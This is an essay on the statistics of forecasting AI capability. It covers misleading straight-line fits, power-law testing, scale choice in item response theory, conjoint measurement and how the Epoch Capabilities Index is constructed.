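R-squared is high here because it compares the fitted line with a flat one. Everyone in the dispute about AI capability agrees that scores have risen, so fitting better than a flat line does not help settle the dispute. A plot of the residuals, the gaps between the curve and the fitted line, is more useful. In this example it would reveal the bend, even though the largest residual is only 1/6, because the curve lies above the line at both ends and below it in the middle.

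Noisy data can mislead in the same way. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* fits a line to data simulated from a quadratic curve with random errors. R-squared is 0.85, although the plot clearly bends.

Correlation, a closely related measure, can even be higher for an equation with the wrong structure than for one with the right structure. Birnbaum (1973) analysed ratings of jobs described by two cues whose effects added together. An equation that multiplied the cues had a correlation of 0.998 with the ratings, while one that added them had only 0.933. The additive equation had the lower correlation because it also assumed that each cue had a straight-line effect, when the effects were curved. The correlation couldn't show that the problem was the equation's scale rather than its structure.

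### The lesson of power laws

Researchers in many fields have already gone through a long episode of trusting straight lines on transformed axes. A quantity follows a power law if the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α) for some constant α. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(x) = constant − α ln x

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Since the economist Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century, researchers have plotted data this way, seen a line and announced a power law.

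The formula shows that power laws give straight lines, but other distributions can give nearly straight ones. For a log-normal distribution, in which ln x follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope on the same axes is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ². If σ is 4, the slope changes by only 0.29 while x grows a hundredfold, a bend that is easy to miss in slightly noisy data.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a stricter procedure. Researchers first estimate the smallest value from which the power law holds, then estimate α by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable. They then test whether the data could plausibly have come from that power law, and finally compare it with alternatives such as the log-normal. The paper applies this procedure to 24 data sets that others had described as power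 laws. Some were consistent with that description, but in several cases the tests ruled it out.

Fitting the line by eye or least squares can also give a badly wrong slope. For 10,000 artificial data points with a true α of 2.5, a least-squares line through the logarithm of the histogram gave an α of 1.5 or lower, depending on the type of data and the width of the bars. Maximum likelihood gave 2.49 and 2.50.

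These mistakes happened even though nobody had tuned the transform. Fixing the scale in advance removes one way of getting a straight line by chance, but the line still has to fit better than other curves that look nearly straight on that scale. This is harder for capability forecasters than for most people who study power laws, because forecasters may have a dozen record-setting AI models instead of thousands of observations. With so few points, a test may fail to reject the straight line only because it has too little statistical power.

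### Is the straight line the simplest?

How simple a curve is depends on how one describes the data. This is a problem for people who defend the straight line as the simplest, and therefore most credible, of the many curves that fit the past about equally well.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date T, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before T. Which word seems more complicated depends on the language used to define it. In English, the definition of grue mentions a date. But if a language had only "grue" and its counterpart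 "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before T and green if not, its speakers would need the date to define green.

Priest (1976), in *Gruesome Simplicity*, applied the problem to curve fitting, where the simplest curve depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a quantity is 1 in one January and 2 in the next. A straight line is the simplest curve whether we plot the quantity, its logarithm or its reciprocal, but each choice gives a different prediction for the third January. A line through the quantity predicts 3, and a line through its logarithm predicts 4. A line through its reciprocal runs from 1 to 0.5 to 0, which means the quantity becomes infinite.

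More data help only within the range they cover. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton generated points from the line y = x, with x between 0 and 0.9 and very little noise, and then replaced x with z = arcsin x. The true relation became y = sin z, which no polynomial can match exactly. Norton fitted polynomials from a straight line up to a quartic. They all fit well within the range of the data but became inaccurate as soon as they were extended beyond it. Likewise, someone fitting polynomials in x would have the same problem with data that follow a straight line in z.

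In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) argues that dependence on language is a problem for every account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because evidence alone doesn't contain enough information to favour one conclusion over another. Norton holds that facts about the subject supply the missing information. When nineteenth-century astronomers discovered a comet, they first fitted a parabola, not a straight line, because they knew that comets usually have very elongated orbits, which look almost exactly like parabolas near the Sun. Calling the parabola the "simplest" curve was shorthand for this knowledge. A forecaster who calls a line on the logit scale the simplest forecast likewise needs a reason to think that AI progress is simple on that scale.

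Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered a different defence in 1994, based on predictive accuracy. A curve with more adjustable numbers can bend to follow random errors, which won't recur in new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had found a way to estimate the damage:

estimated predictive accuracy = ln(likelihood of the best fit) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A quadratic has one more than a straight line, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to justify the extra term. On this view, simplicity matters because it limits overfitting, whether or not nature is simple.

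In *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution*, DeVito (1997) objected that the method can choose between hypotheses only after someone has chosen how to conceptualise the world, so the original problem returns as what DeVito calls the "world-fitting problem". Defenders of the method reply that k stands for a quantity in Akaike's theorem that stays the same when the hypotheses are rewritten in other variables, rather than for a count of symbols in a formula.

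The reply works, but it doesn't make straight lines special again. Straight lines on the logit scale bend on other scales, but they have two adjustable numbers on every scale. Straight lines on the complementary log-log scale also have two. The penalty is the same for both families, so only the fit can separate them, and near 50% they fit almost equally well. If the forecaster also tuned λ, k rises from 2 to 3. If the forecaster designed a transform around five scores, k is about 5 and the perfect fit is only weak evidence.

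The remaining argument is for using few adjustable numbers, which counts against unnecessary bends and transforms tailored to the data but gives no reason to favour straight lines. Akaike's estimate also concerns new data from the same process over the same range, so, like Carroll and Ruppert's result, it doesn't cover extrapolation. Forecasters can use it to detect overfitting to past scores, but not to show that a trend will continue.

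### What to fix in advance

The surest way to remove these freedoms is to publish the forecast before the results exist. Pimpale and colleagues published dated forecasts in February 2025 that others could later score against new AI models. Such a forecast is a real test only if it fixes in advance the choices that could otherwise be changed later to make the line fit.

The forecaster has to specify the transform in full. "Logit" isn't enough if the test has a guessing floor or faulty questions, because the assumed minimum and maximum scores affect every transformed value near those limits. The forecaster also needs a rule for handling scores of zero. If λ is adjustable, the forecaster should state in advance how they will estimate it and the cutoff date for the data.

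The choice of data needs the same care as the choice of transform. It includes the version of the benchmark, the tools the AI models may use, the number of attempts, and which models count. A line through only the record-setting models gives a different forecast from a line through every release. The rules should also cover unreleased models and benchmarks that are corrected halfway through.

The next things to fix in advance are the trend shape, the fitting method and the start date. Almost any result could be called "roughly straight", so a better commitment gives a numerical forecast with an 80% interval, alongside the forecasts from a bending curve and from a straight line on another scale. If all three predict nearly the same score, an accurate straight-line forecast is not evidence that the trend is straight.

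Which forecaster scores better can depend on how errors are measured. Suppose one forecaster predicts 98% and the result is 99%, while another predicts 50% on a different test and the result is 60%. The second error is ten times as large in percentage points, but the first is larger in logits (0.70 against 0.41). People who prefer different transforms can still compare their forecasts fairly by measuring errors in pass rates, or in months early or late, provided they agree on the measure beforehand.

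Finally, the commitment needs a publication date and a scoring date. The scoring date should be late enough that the rival forecasts differ by more than the expected noise. In the example that rose from 10 to 100 minutes, the lines for λ = 0 and λ = 0.25 give about 178 and 151 minutes one year after the last measurement, and about 562 and 311 minutes three years after it.

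## Whether equal steps on an ability scale are equal gains

A forecaster can fix every choice in advance, predict the scores correctly, and still be wrong to say that AI is improving at a steady rate. Accurate predictions show that the curve continued as expected, but "steady" also implies that each step on the ability scale is an equal improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argued that no current measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. Psychologists and education researchers have debated the same question about human test scores for decades, and most of the relevant mathematics and evidence comes from them.

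### Ordinal and interval scales

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. Every strictly increasing transform keeps that order, so the transformed numbers carry the same information. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps also mean something. For any four values w, x, y and z, the ratio

(x − w)/(z − y)

has to stay the same, and only affine changes guarantee this. An added constant cancels within each gap, and a multiplying constant cancels between the top and the bottom.

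Suppose three AI models, released a year apart, have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. If the scale is only ordinal, their squares (1, 4 and 9) or logarithms (0, 0.69 and 1.10) would represent their abilities equally well. The second step is as large as the first on the original scale, 1.67 times as large after squaring, and 0.58 times as large after taking logarithms. Progress can therefore be described as steady, accelerating or slowing, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one description. The claim that one release was "twice the jump of the last one" also depends on which of these scales is used. The claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another requires a true zero as well as comparable steps. Celsius has no true zero, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

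Many claims need only an ordinal scale. The post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard maths problems. An AI model that solves half of them is probably better at maths than one that solves a third, whatever the scale. Changing the scale also doesn't change the date on which an AI model first reaches a given score, so a safety threshold set at a fixed score doesn't need equal steps, but one set at double or five times the earlier rate of progress does.

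### Lord's result

Test researchers call the family of statistical models that combine ability, difficulty and a success curve item response theory. Frederic Lord, one of its founders, showed how little these statistical models reveal about the spacing of abilities. The argument takes four steps:

1. Start with a statistical model in which AI model i, with ability θᵢ, succeeds at task j with probability S(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where bⱼ is the task's difficulty.
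2. Pick any strictly increasing function g and give each AI model the new ability ηᵢ = g(θᵢ).
3. Give each task the new success curve Sⱼ*(η) = S(aⱼ(g⁻¹(η) − bⱼ)).
4. The new prediction is Sⱼ*(ηᵢ) = S(aⱼ(g⁻¹(g(θᵢ)) − bⱼ)) = S(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), exactly the old one.

Both versions predict the same probabilities, so they fit any set of results equally well. Adding more tasks or AI models doesn't help distinguish them, because step 3 also adjusts the curve for each new task.

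Lord had a practical reason to change the scale. In six sets of test data, Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, found that harder questions tended to have a higher value of a, which test researchers call discrimination. A transform of the ability scale removed this pattern. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, a review for education researchers, gives one such transform, up to a change of unit:

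ω = −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

This transformation always increases with θ, so it keeps everyone in the same order, but it changes the gaps between them. Although the steps from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2 are equal on the θ scale, the second is about 2.9 times as large as the first on the new scale. Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring one scale to the other.

### Steady growth and exponential growth on the same data

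The simplest case is the Rasch form, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which every task has the same discrimination:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The statistician Allan Birnbaum's 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* rewrites it with exponentials. If A = e^θ and D = e^b, then

P = A/(A + D)

Suppose ability rises by 1 each year, and consider a task with difficulty 2:

| Year | Ability θ | A = e^θ | Success rate |
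|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 88% |

The second column rises in a straight line and the third grows exponentially, but both give the same success rates.

The exponential version has a direct meaning, because the odds of success are A/D. Doubling A therefore doubles the odds on every task, and an AI model with A = 0 would always fail. Statisticians use the same formula for contests between two players, where A and D are the players' strengths. Elo ratings are the logarithms of those strengths in another unit.

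### The case for equal steps

In the Rasch form, the log-odds of success are θ − b, so raising ability by 1 adds 1 to the log-odds on every task. The step from 0 to 1 has the same effect on the log-odds as the step from 3 to 4, which is the best reason to call the two steps equal.

This also answers part of Lord's argument. Ballou accepts that a transformed scale fits the data just as well, but objects that the fit isn't the only information in the data. Suppose AI model B succeeds at a hard task as often as model A succeeds at an easier one. The step from A to B then exactly offsets the added difficulty. If model C succeeds at the hard task as often as B succeeds at the easier one, the step from B to C offsets the same added difficulty, so the two steps are equal in a way that researchers can check against results. After an arbitrary transform, the models' scores no longer show that the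 steps are equal.

An ability scale keeps its interval status when tasks differ in discrimination, as long as their success curves have the same shape apart from being shifted and stretched. A step in ability from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the log-odds of success on task j by aⱼ(θ₂ − θ₁), where aⱼ is the task's discrimination. Dividing this by the change from another step, θ₃ to θ₄, cancels aⱼ, so if one step changes the log-odds twice as much as another on one task, it does so on every task. This supports Ballou, who thinks some supporters of the Rasch form go too far when they argue that only tests with equal discriminations can produce an interval scale.

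Calling the steps in θ equal still involves a choice, however, because the results don't show whether a gain in ability is really an addition or a multiplication. Equal steps in θ add the same amount to the log-odds on every task, which is the same as saying that equal ratios of A multiply the odds on every task by the same amount.

Equal effects on log-odds can also differ from what people mean by equal learning. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 units of ability in the Rasch form, whether the question is about counting or algebra. Ballou showed colleagues and graduate students two sets of seven maths questions, one at about second-grade level and the other at about ninth-grade level. Ballou asked them to imagine one student who could answer two of the easy questions and another who could answer two of the hard ones, and to say who would have to learn more mathematics to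 answer all seven in their set. Of 108 people, 47 chose the student with the hard questions, 13 chose the other student and 33 thought the answer was indeterminate. Only 15 said both would have to learn the same amount, as the Rasch form implies. The survey was informal, but it shows that the scale's definition of a gain isn't the obvious one.

### Testing for equal steps without a success curve

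In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when an interval scale can be constructed from order alone. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, starts with a table whose cells depend on two factors, such as success rates that depend on the AI model and the task. If the order of the cells meets certain conditions, researchers can use that order alone to give every row and column a number, so that cells with higher success rates have larger sums of their row and column numbers. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Researchers don't have to assume a logistic or any other curve.

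The most useful condition to check is double cancellation. Take three AI models, A, B and C, and three tasks, and write P(A, easy) for A's success rate on the easy task. The condition is:

if P(A, medium) ≥ P(B, hard) and P(B, easy) ≥ P(C, medium), then P(A, easy) ≥ P(C, hard)

To see why, suppose the order follows sums, where a, b and c are the AI models' abilities and h, m and e are how easy each task is. The first two inequalities then mean that a + m ≥ b + h and b + e ≥ c + m. Adding them and cancelling b and m from both sides gives a + e ≥ c + h.

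Here is an invented table that fails:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| AI model B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| AI model C | 60% | 70% | 90% |

A does better on medium tasks than B does on hard ones (30% against 20%), so switching from hard to medium is worth more than the gap between A and B. B does better on easy tasks than C does on medium ones (80% against 70%), so switching from medium to easy is worth more than the gap between B and C. Switching from hard to easy should then be worth more than the gap between A and C, which means A should do better on easy tasks than C does on hard ones. But A succeeds on 50% of easy tasks and C on 60% of hard ones. No increasing transform can fix this, because it would keep the success rates in the same order. The table would have passed the test if A had succeeded on 65% of easy tasks.

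Van Adrichem and colleagues varied model size and hint size and found roughly parallel lines, which are evidence of the same kind of structure. Their map had measured quantities on both axes, but conjoint measurement works even when the rows and columns have only names.

### What the tests found

Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), checked double cancellation in two sets of human data. The first recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people released on parole, such as whether they had a history of drug use. The second, which Rasch had used to show that the Rasch form worked, came from an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. For each data set, they grouped people by total score, tabulated each group's success rate on each item or set of items, and examined every combination of three rows and three columns.

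In the harder direction of the test, 690 of the 2,916 testable combinations in the parole data (24%) broke the condition, as did 625 of 5,586 (11%) in the recruits' data. Both rates are well above the 0.2% to 2.6% found in an earlier study of how people combine sounds heard in both ears.

Yet when Perline and colleagues used a program to find the increasing transform that came closest to making each table additive, the resulting abilities had correlations of 0.997 and 0.990 with the Rasch abilities. This is some evidence for the logit, because the program could have chosen a very different transform. But it isn't an independent test, because grouping people by total score is justified only if the Rasch form holds. Two scales can also correlate very highly when the relation between them is curved, as happened in the straight-line fits to curved data.

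Some violations may be noise, since the success rates are estimates. To address this, Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, used an improved version of a Bayesian method that estimates the true success probabilities while requiring them to follow the order that conjoint measurement demands. Domingue tried the method on simulated data and then on a reading assessment intended to have equal intervals. In a 2012 dissertation with the same title, Domingue had found that the Rasch form squeezes low abilities together when applied to certain data that don't follow it. The distortions were small in simulations of how researchers use such scores to compare schools and teaching programmes.

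These tests need a lot of data. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* examines how well such checks work with 250 and 1,000 test takers. Epoch's index covers about 200 AI models, and most have scores on fewer than half of its roughly 50 benchmarks.

AI researchers have one large advantage over researchers who test people, because they can routinely reset a model between attempts and estimate each success probability directly by repeating the same question. Perline and colleagues pointed out that they could have done this with people if earlier attempts didn't affect later ones, which is impossible. With 50 attempts per cell, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the 50% and 60% in the invented table could easily be in the wrong order. With 800 attempts, the standard error falls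 to 2.5 points. Testing a few dozen AI models this many times on the same few dozen tasks would be expensive, but it would provide better evidence about equal steps than most human tests can.

### Michell's objection and Mokken's alternative

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that test researchers should have tested whether mental abilities are quantities, but have mostly assumed that they are. A statistical model assigns numbers to abilities whether or not those abilities have the structure of numbers. Fitting the Rasch form to a set of scores therefore can't turn them into an interval scale if they don't already have the right structure.

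Michell also points out the seeming paradox that making a test perfectly precise would destroy its interval scale. Suppose each task has a sharp cutoff, so that every AI model above it always succeeds and every AI model below it always fails. A model that passes the ten easiest tasks is better than one that passes nine, but the results don't show how far apart the ninth and tenth tasks are. Information about spacing comes only from tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and a perfectly precise test has none.

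One reply is that a sharp cutoff is less informative than it looks, because each task gives only a yes or a no, while a gradual success curve gives a probability. This works if the variation is part of the ability itself, as when an AI model solves a type of problem 70% of the time, but not if the variation comes from mistakes in the test. The psychologist Norman Cliff, quoted in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*, went further and argued in 1993 that test data contain too much error for the evidence for interval scales to be compelling.

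Researchers who doubt the curve assumptions can use Mokken scaling instead. It requires success on each task to rise with ability but allows the curves to have different shapes. Researchers can then include tasks that don't follow the logistic curve, but they can only rank AI models. Lewis says either choice has a drawback. A researcher can select tasks that satisfy the Rasch form and get equal steps, but only in the ability to answer those tasks, or accept a wider range of tasks and lose the equal steps.

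### How much the scale matters in school testing

Schools have tried to measure growth over long periods by linking tests for different ages into one scale, much as forecasters link AI benchmarks. In a 1986 paper, the testing researcher Wendy Yen published average scores from the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, which its publisher had put on an item response theory scale in 1981. On that scale, maths scores rose by 186 points between first and second grade and by less than one point between eleventh and twelfth. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out students' scores are, fell from 158 in first grade to 20 in twelfth.

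A later scale from the Northwest Evaluation Association gives a different picture of how students spread out. The table uses figures from both scales that Ballou reports:

| Maths scale | Gain, grade 2 to 3 | Gain, grade 8 to 9 | Standard deviation, grade 2 | Standard deviation, grade 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, 1981 | 67 | 8 | 77 | 17 |
| Northwest Evaluation Association, 2005 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 17.4 |

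The units differ, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Both scales show growth slowing sharply, but the gaps between students shrink by more than three-quarters on the 1981 scale and grow by almost half on the 2005 scale. The students and questions also differed, so the choice of scale may not fully explain this disagreement. Yen concluded that nobody could identify the right scale until researchers had defined achievement much better, and doubted that they could.

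Ballou isolated the effect of the scale by changing it for a single set of results, from 98,760 students in one southern US state. A gently curved transform was enough to make the typical student's gain about equal in every grade, but it reversed which students appeared to be learning most. To keep their rank between second and third grade, students near the top (at the 90th percentile) had to gain 0.95 times as much as those near the bottom (at the 10th percentile) on the original scale, and 7.9 times as much on the new one.

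The same problem affects research on inequality. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied reading scores from two large US surveys. On the published scales, the gap between Black and white children grew from 0.25 to 0.61 standard deviations between kindergarten and third grade in one survey, and from 0.4 to about 0.75 in the other. Bond and Lang then searched for transforms of the scores that preserved their order but made this growth as large or as small as possible. The order alone showed only that the gap had grown by between 0 and 0.6 standard deviations. In one survey, plausible transforms reversed the growth.

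Bond and Lang illustrate this with four students and a test with four levels, a to d. Two Black students score a and c, and two white students score b and c. A year later, each student has moved up one level. If levels b and c are almost the same, the gap between the two groups falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If a and b are almost the same, and so are c and d, the gap rises from zero to 1.15.

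The size of a gap at one time can be much more certain than its growth. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang placed the third-grade gap between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations without choosing a scale. Growth is harder to measure because it compares gaps in different parts of the scale. AI capability trends have the same weakness, since they compare gains by weak AI models with later gains by much stronger ones.

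One option is to define equal steps by their consequences. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that students with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant. Their scale has a clear meaning, but only in terms of future education, and a scale based on earnings might give a different result.

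### From answering questions to being capable

Lewis argues that AI forecasters face two problems. The first is linking benchmark scores to an interval scale of how good AI models are at answering benchmark questions. The second is linking that scale to capability, which is what people want to know about. Both links usually preserve order, because an AI model that scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. But a link preserves the sizes of gaps only if it is almost a law of nature.

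A sprinter's time measures almost exactly what we mean by "fast", so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Footballing ability is harder to measure. Running speed has equal units, and faster players tend to be better, but a player who gains a metre per second doesn't gain a fixed amount of footballing ability.

If a set of maths questions fit the Rasch model perfectly, each step on the scale would add the same log-odds of answering a question correctly, but not necessarily the same amount of mathematical capability. The importance of a gain also depends on the task. An autopilot that succeeds 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value may come from the last fraction of a percent. But an AI model that makes a major scientific discovery in 1% of its attempts could already be transformative.

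Ballou's review uses a story to make the same point about conjoint measurement. A firm rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records only the output of each pair. A measurement expert finds that the results meet the conditions for conjoint measurement and gives each worker a number on an interval scale. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. If three workers are busy 25%, 50% and 100% of the time, the steps between them on the engineer's scale are 25 and 50 percentage points. On the expert's scale the steps are equal, because that scale is the logarithm of the engineer's. Both are legitimate interval scales, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which property it cares about.

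Lewis gives an example from METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this gain of 426 minutes would be larger than all earlier progress in AI, which had brought the horizon to 293. Few people would accept that, but anyone who rejects it needs a different scale, and the horizon figures alone don't supply one. The example is strong evidence against treating minutes as equal units of capability, but it doesn't count against using the trend to forecast future horizons.

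Lewis thinks some scales are better than others, because people can sometimes rank the gaps between scores as well as the scores themselves. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, capability is surely closer to a straight-line function of Epoch's index than to its 250th power. This rules out absurd scales but leaves many reasonable ones, and a claim that progress has sped up by 50% could depend on which of those a forecaster uses. Where possible, Lewis would replace general questions about capability with specific ones, such as how many cyberattacks occur. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of capability.

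### Sharing a curve shape and knowing the shape

One reader replied that almost everyone who works on these measures already agrees with the post. Another argued that Epoch's index and METR's horizons express the same thing in different units, so straight-line progress on one is exponential progress on the other. That agrees with the Rasch algebra and removes the apparent conflict between the two charts, but it doesn't show in which units equal steps are equal gains. A third described how engineers avoid the problem by using things they can measure to predict outcomes they care about, such as the chance that an AI model can solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week. Forecasters who do this don't need a general scale of capability, but they still have to choose a curve to extend.

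The most useful reply separated the assumption that all benchmarks have success curves of the same shape, apart from shifts and stretches, from the assumption that this shape is logistic. A reader noticed that Lewis had called the choice of curve a minor issue while also arguing that the whole scale depends on it. Lewis agreed with the distinction. Replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one for all benchmarks would change some details but probably keep the broad trend, while letting the shape differ between benchmarks is much more serious.

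In Lord's derivation, the adjusted curves Sⱼ* usually have different shapes for different tasks, so allowing any set of shapes also allows any spacing of abilities. Requiring a shared shape removes most of that freedom. If the curves also differ only by shifts, Levine's theorem fixes the scale except for its zero and unit, and researchers can estimate the shape from the data without assuming it is logistic.

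The shared shape also matters because designers choose new benchmarks to separate the best current AI models. Suppose real progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Scores on each one would still climb quickly from low to high, and progress could look steady. A statistical model can correct for this by giving the narrower benchmarks a higher discrimination, but only on the assumption that their curves otherwise have the same shape. Lewis suspects that a change in the kind of benchmark may explain part of an apparent acceleration in 2024.

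Lewis doubts the assumption because there is no obvious reason for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks to share a curve. This doubt is reasonable, but the assumption can be tested. According to Birnbaum's chapter, researchers can choose the curve for one test freely, because this choice only defines the ability scale. The results then determine the curve for a second test, which may or may not have the same shape. The ranges of the two tests have to overlap, as in the check on two series of scores.

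Small departures from a shared shape may do little harm within one benchmark, as Domingue's simulations suggest for school tests. They matter more in a long chain of benchmarks if they all go in the same direction. Suppose one unit on the scale represents 5% less real ability each time a new benchmark replaces an old one. After ten replacements, a unit represents 60% of the ability it did at the start, so steady progress looks 1.67 times as fast. That is far below a threshold of five times the earlier rate, but it is two-thirds of the increase needed to reach Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling.

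## Whether the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a long chain of this kind. It links easy benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles from 2019, to very hard ones such as FrontierMath. The method comes from Ho and colleagues. Their logistic equation has an ability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each benchmark. They fitted it to 1,324 scores at once, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five of the 6,802 possible scores are missing. To keep enough overlap, they left out any AI model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

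The fit has 255 parameters: 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 discriminations. The researchers set two of them by hand, WinoGrande's difficulty and discrimination, because the scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

A computer finds the other 253 numbers by least squares, with a mild penalty that discourages extreme values. Epoch refits everything as new results arrive, so an AI model's position can shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed.

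### How overlapping scores link two benchmarks

Suppose AI model P scores 88% on an old benchmark with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and model Q scores 92%. On a new, harder benchmark, P scores 27% and Q scores 38%. In logits, Q leads P by 0.45 on the old benchmark and by 0.51 on the new one, so the new benchmark's discrimination is 0.51/0.45, or about 1.1. A third model, R, scores 73% on the new benchmark, which is 1.99 logits above P. Dividing 1.99 by the discrimination puts R about 1.8 units of ability above P, although R has no score on the old benchmark.

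The link can depend heavily on a single score. If Q had scored 90% on the old benchmark instead of 92%, the new benchmark's estimated discrimination would be about 2.5, and R would be only 0.8 units ahead of P. A single score matters much less in the real fit, which averages over many AI models. But AI models that took both an old and a new benchmark may score near the top of the old one and near the bottom of the new one, where the assumed shape of the success curve matters most. Most scores on the newest benchmarks are still low, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks as a result.

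Giving each AI model a single ability makes sense only if AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. These correlations are good evidence for a common factor, but the equation's errors still follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models do the opposite. An AI model's place on the index therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions and answers.

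### What leaving out the dates rules out

Ho and colleagues did not give their fit any dates, which a transform designed to straighten a trend would need. The fit therefore could not arrange the abilities along a line, and the abilities could have come out accelerating or slowing down. This is the best reason to think that the line is not built in, and a simulation supports it. The researchers simulated AI models whose ability suddenly began to rise twice as fast, generated benchmark scores for them, and estimated the abilities from those scores. With moderate noise, they could detect the change within two to three months.

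This argument has limits. The fit applies the logistic curve to every benchmark, and that curve still determines how much ability each gain in score represents, as Lord's result showed. Dates also affect the fit indirectly, because designers choose questions that current AI models often get wrong, which makes a benchmark's difficulty depend on when they wrote it. Whoever draws the trend then decides which AI models to include and where the series starts.

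Ho and colleagues based their main trend on AI models released since 2023 that set a new high when they came out. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test whether the trend depended on a few benchmarks, they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the equation 100 times. The median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also tested whether progress looked faster on the benchmarks that AI developers favour. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report in their own announcements. That difference is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large.

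These checks show that the trend's average slope is robust, but they are weak evidence that the trend is straight. A bent curve also has an average slope, and dropping benchmarks at random can leave the bend in place. All 100 refits used the same success curve.

Changing the start date has a larger effect. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42 units a year (interval 0.37 to 0.46). A straight trend should have about the same slope over any period, so the drop suggests a bend, though it isn't conclusive because only a handful of AI models cover the years from 2019 to 2023.

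### Two success curves that fit about equally well

In Ho and colleagues' comparison, the logistic curve had an R-squared of 0.864 and the clipped ramp had 0.868. The two also did about equally well in cross-validation, which fits the equation to nine-tenths of the scores, predicts the rest, and repeats this for each tenth. The logistic curve did better on Akaike's measure, by about 9 units of log-likelihood. That would be clear evidence for the logistic curve if the errors were independent, but the pattern with Claude and Gemini suggests that they aren't.

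The scores are unlikely to distinguish these curves. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over 5.6 units of ability stays within 6 percentage points of the standard logistic curve everywhere, while the typical error of both fits is about 10 points. But the curves differ greatly in how much ability they require for gains near the top. On the ramp, going from 90% to 99% takes less than a quarter as much ability as going from 50% to 90%, while on the logistic curve it takes slightly more ability than going from 50% to 90%.

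The curves nearly agree in the middle, so an AI model with middling scores on several benchmarks should get a similar ability estimate from either. This supports the broad upward trend. But the scores fit both curves, so they can't show which spacing of abilities is right. If a new AI model has nearly solved most of its benchmarks, its estimated lead depends heavily on which curve is used.

Lewis compared the index with simple rank as evidence that the broad trend would remain if a different curve were used. The correlation is about 0.97, so a chart of the AI models' ranks looks very similar to a chart of the index. But rank doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models, and it depends on how often companies release them. A company that splits one large improvement into a hundred small releases adds a hundred places to the ranking instead of one. Since the two charts are so alike, the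 look of the index's chart is poor evidence that the index's steps are equal.

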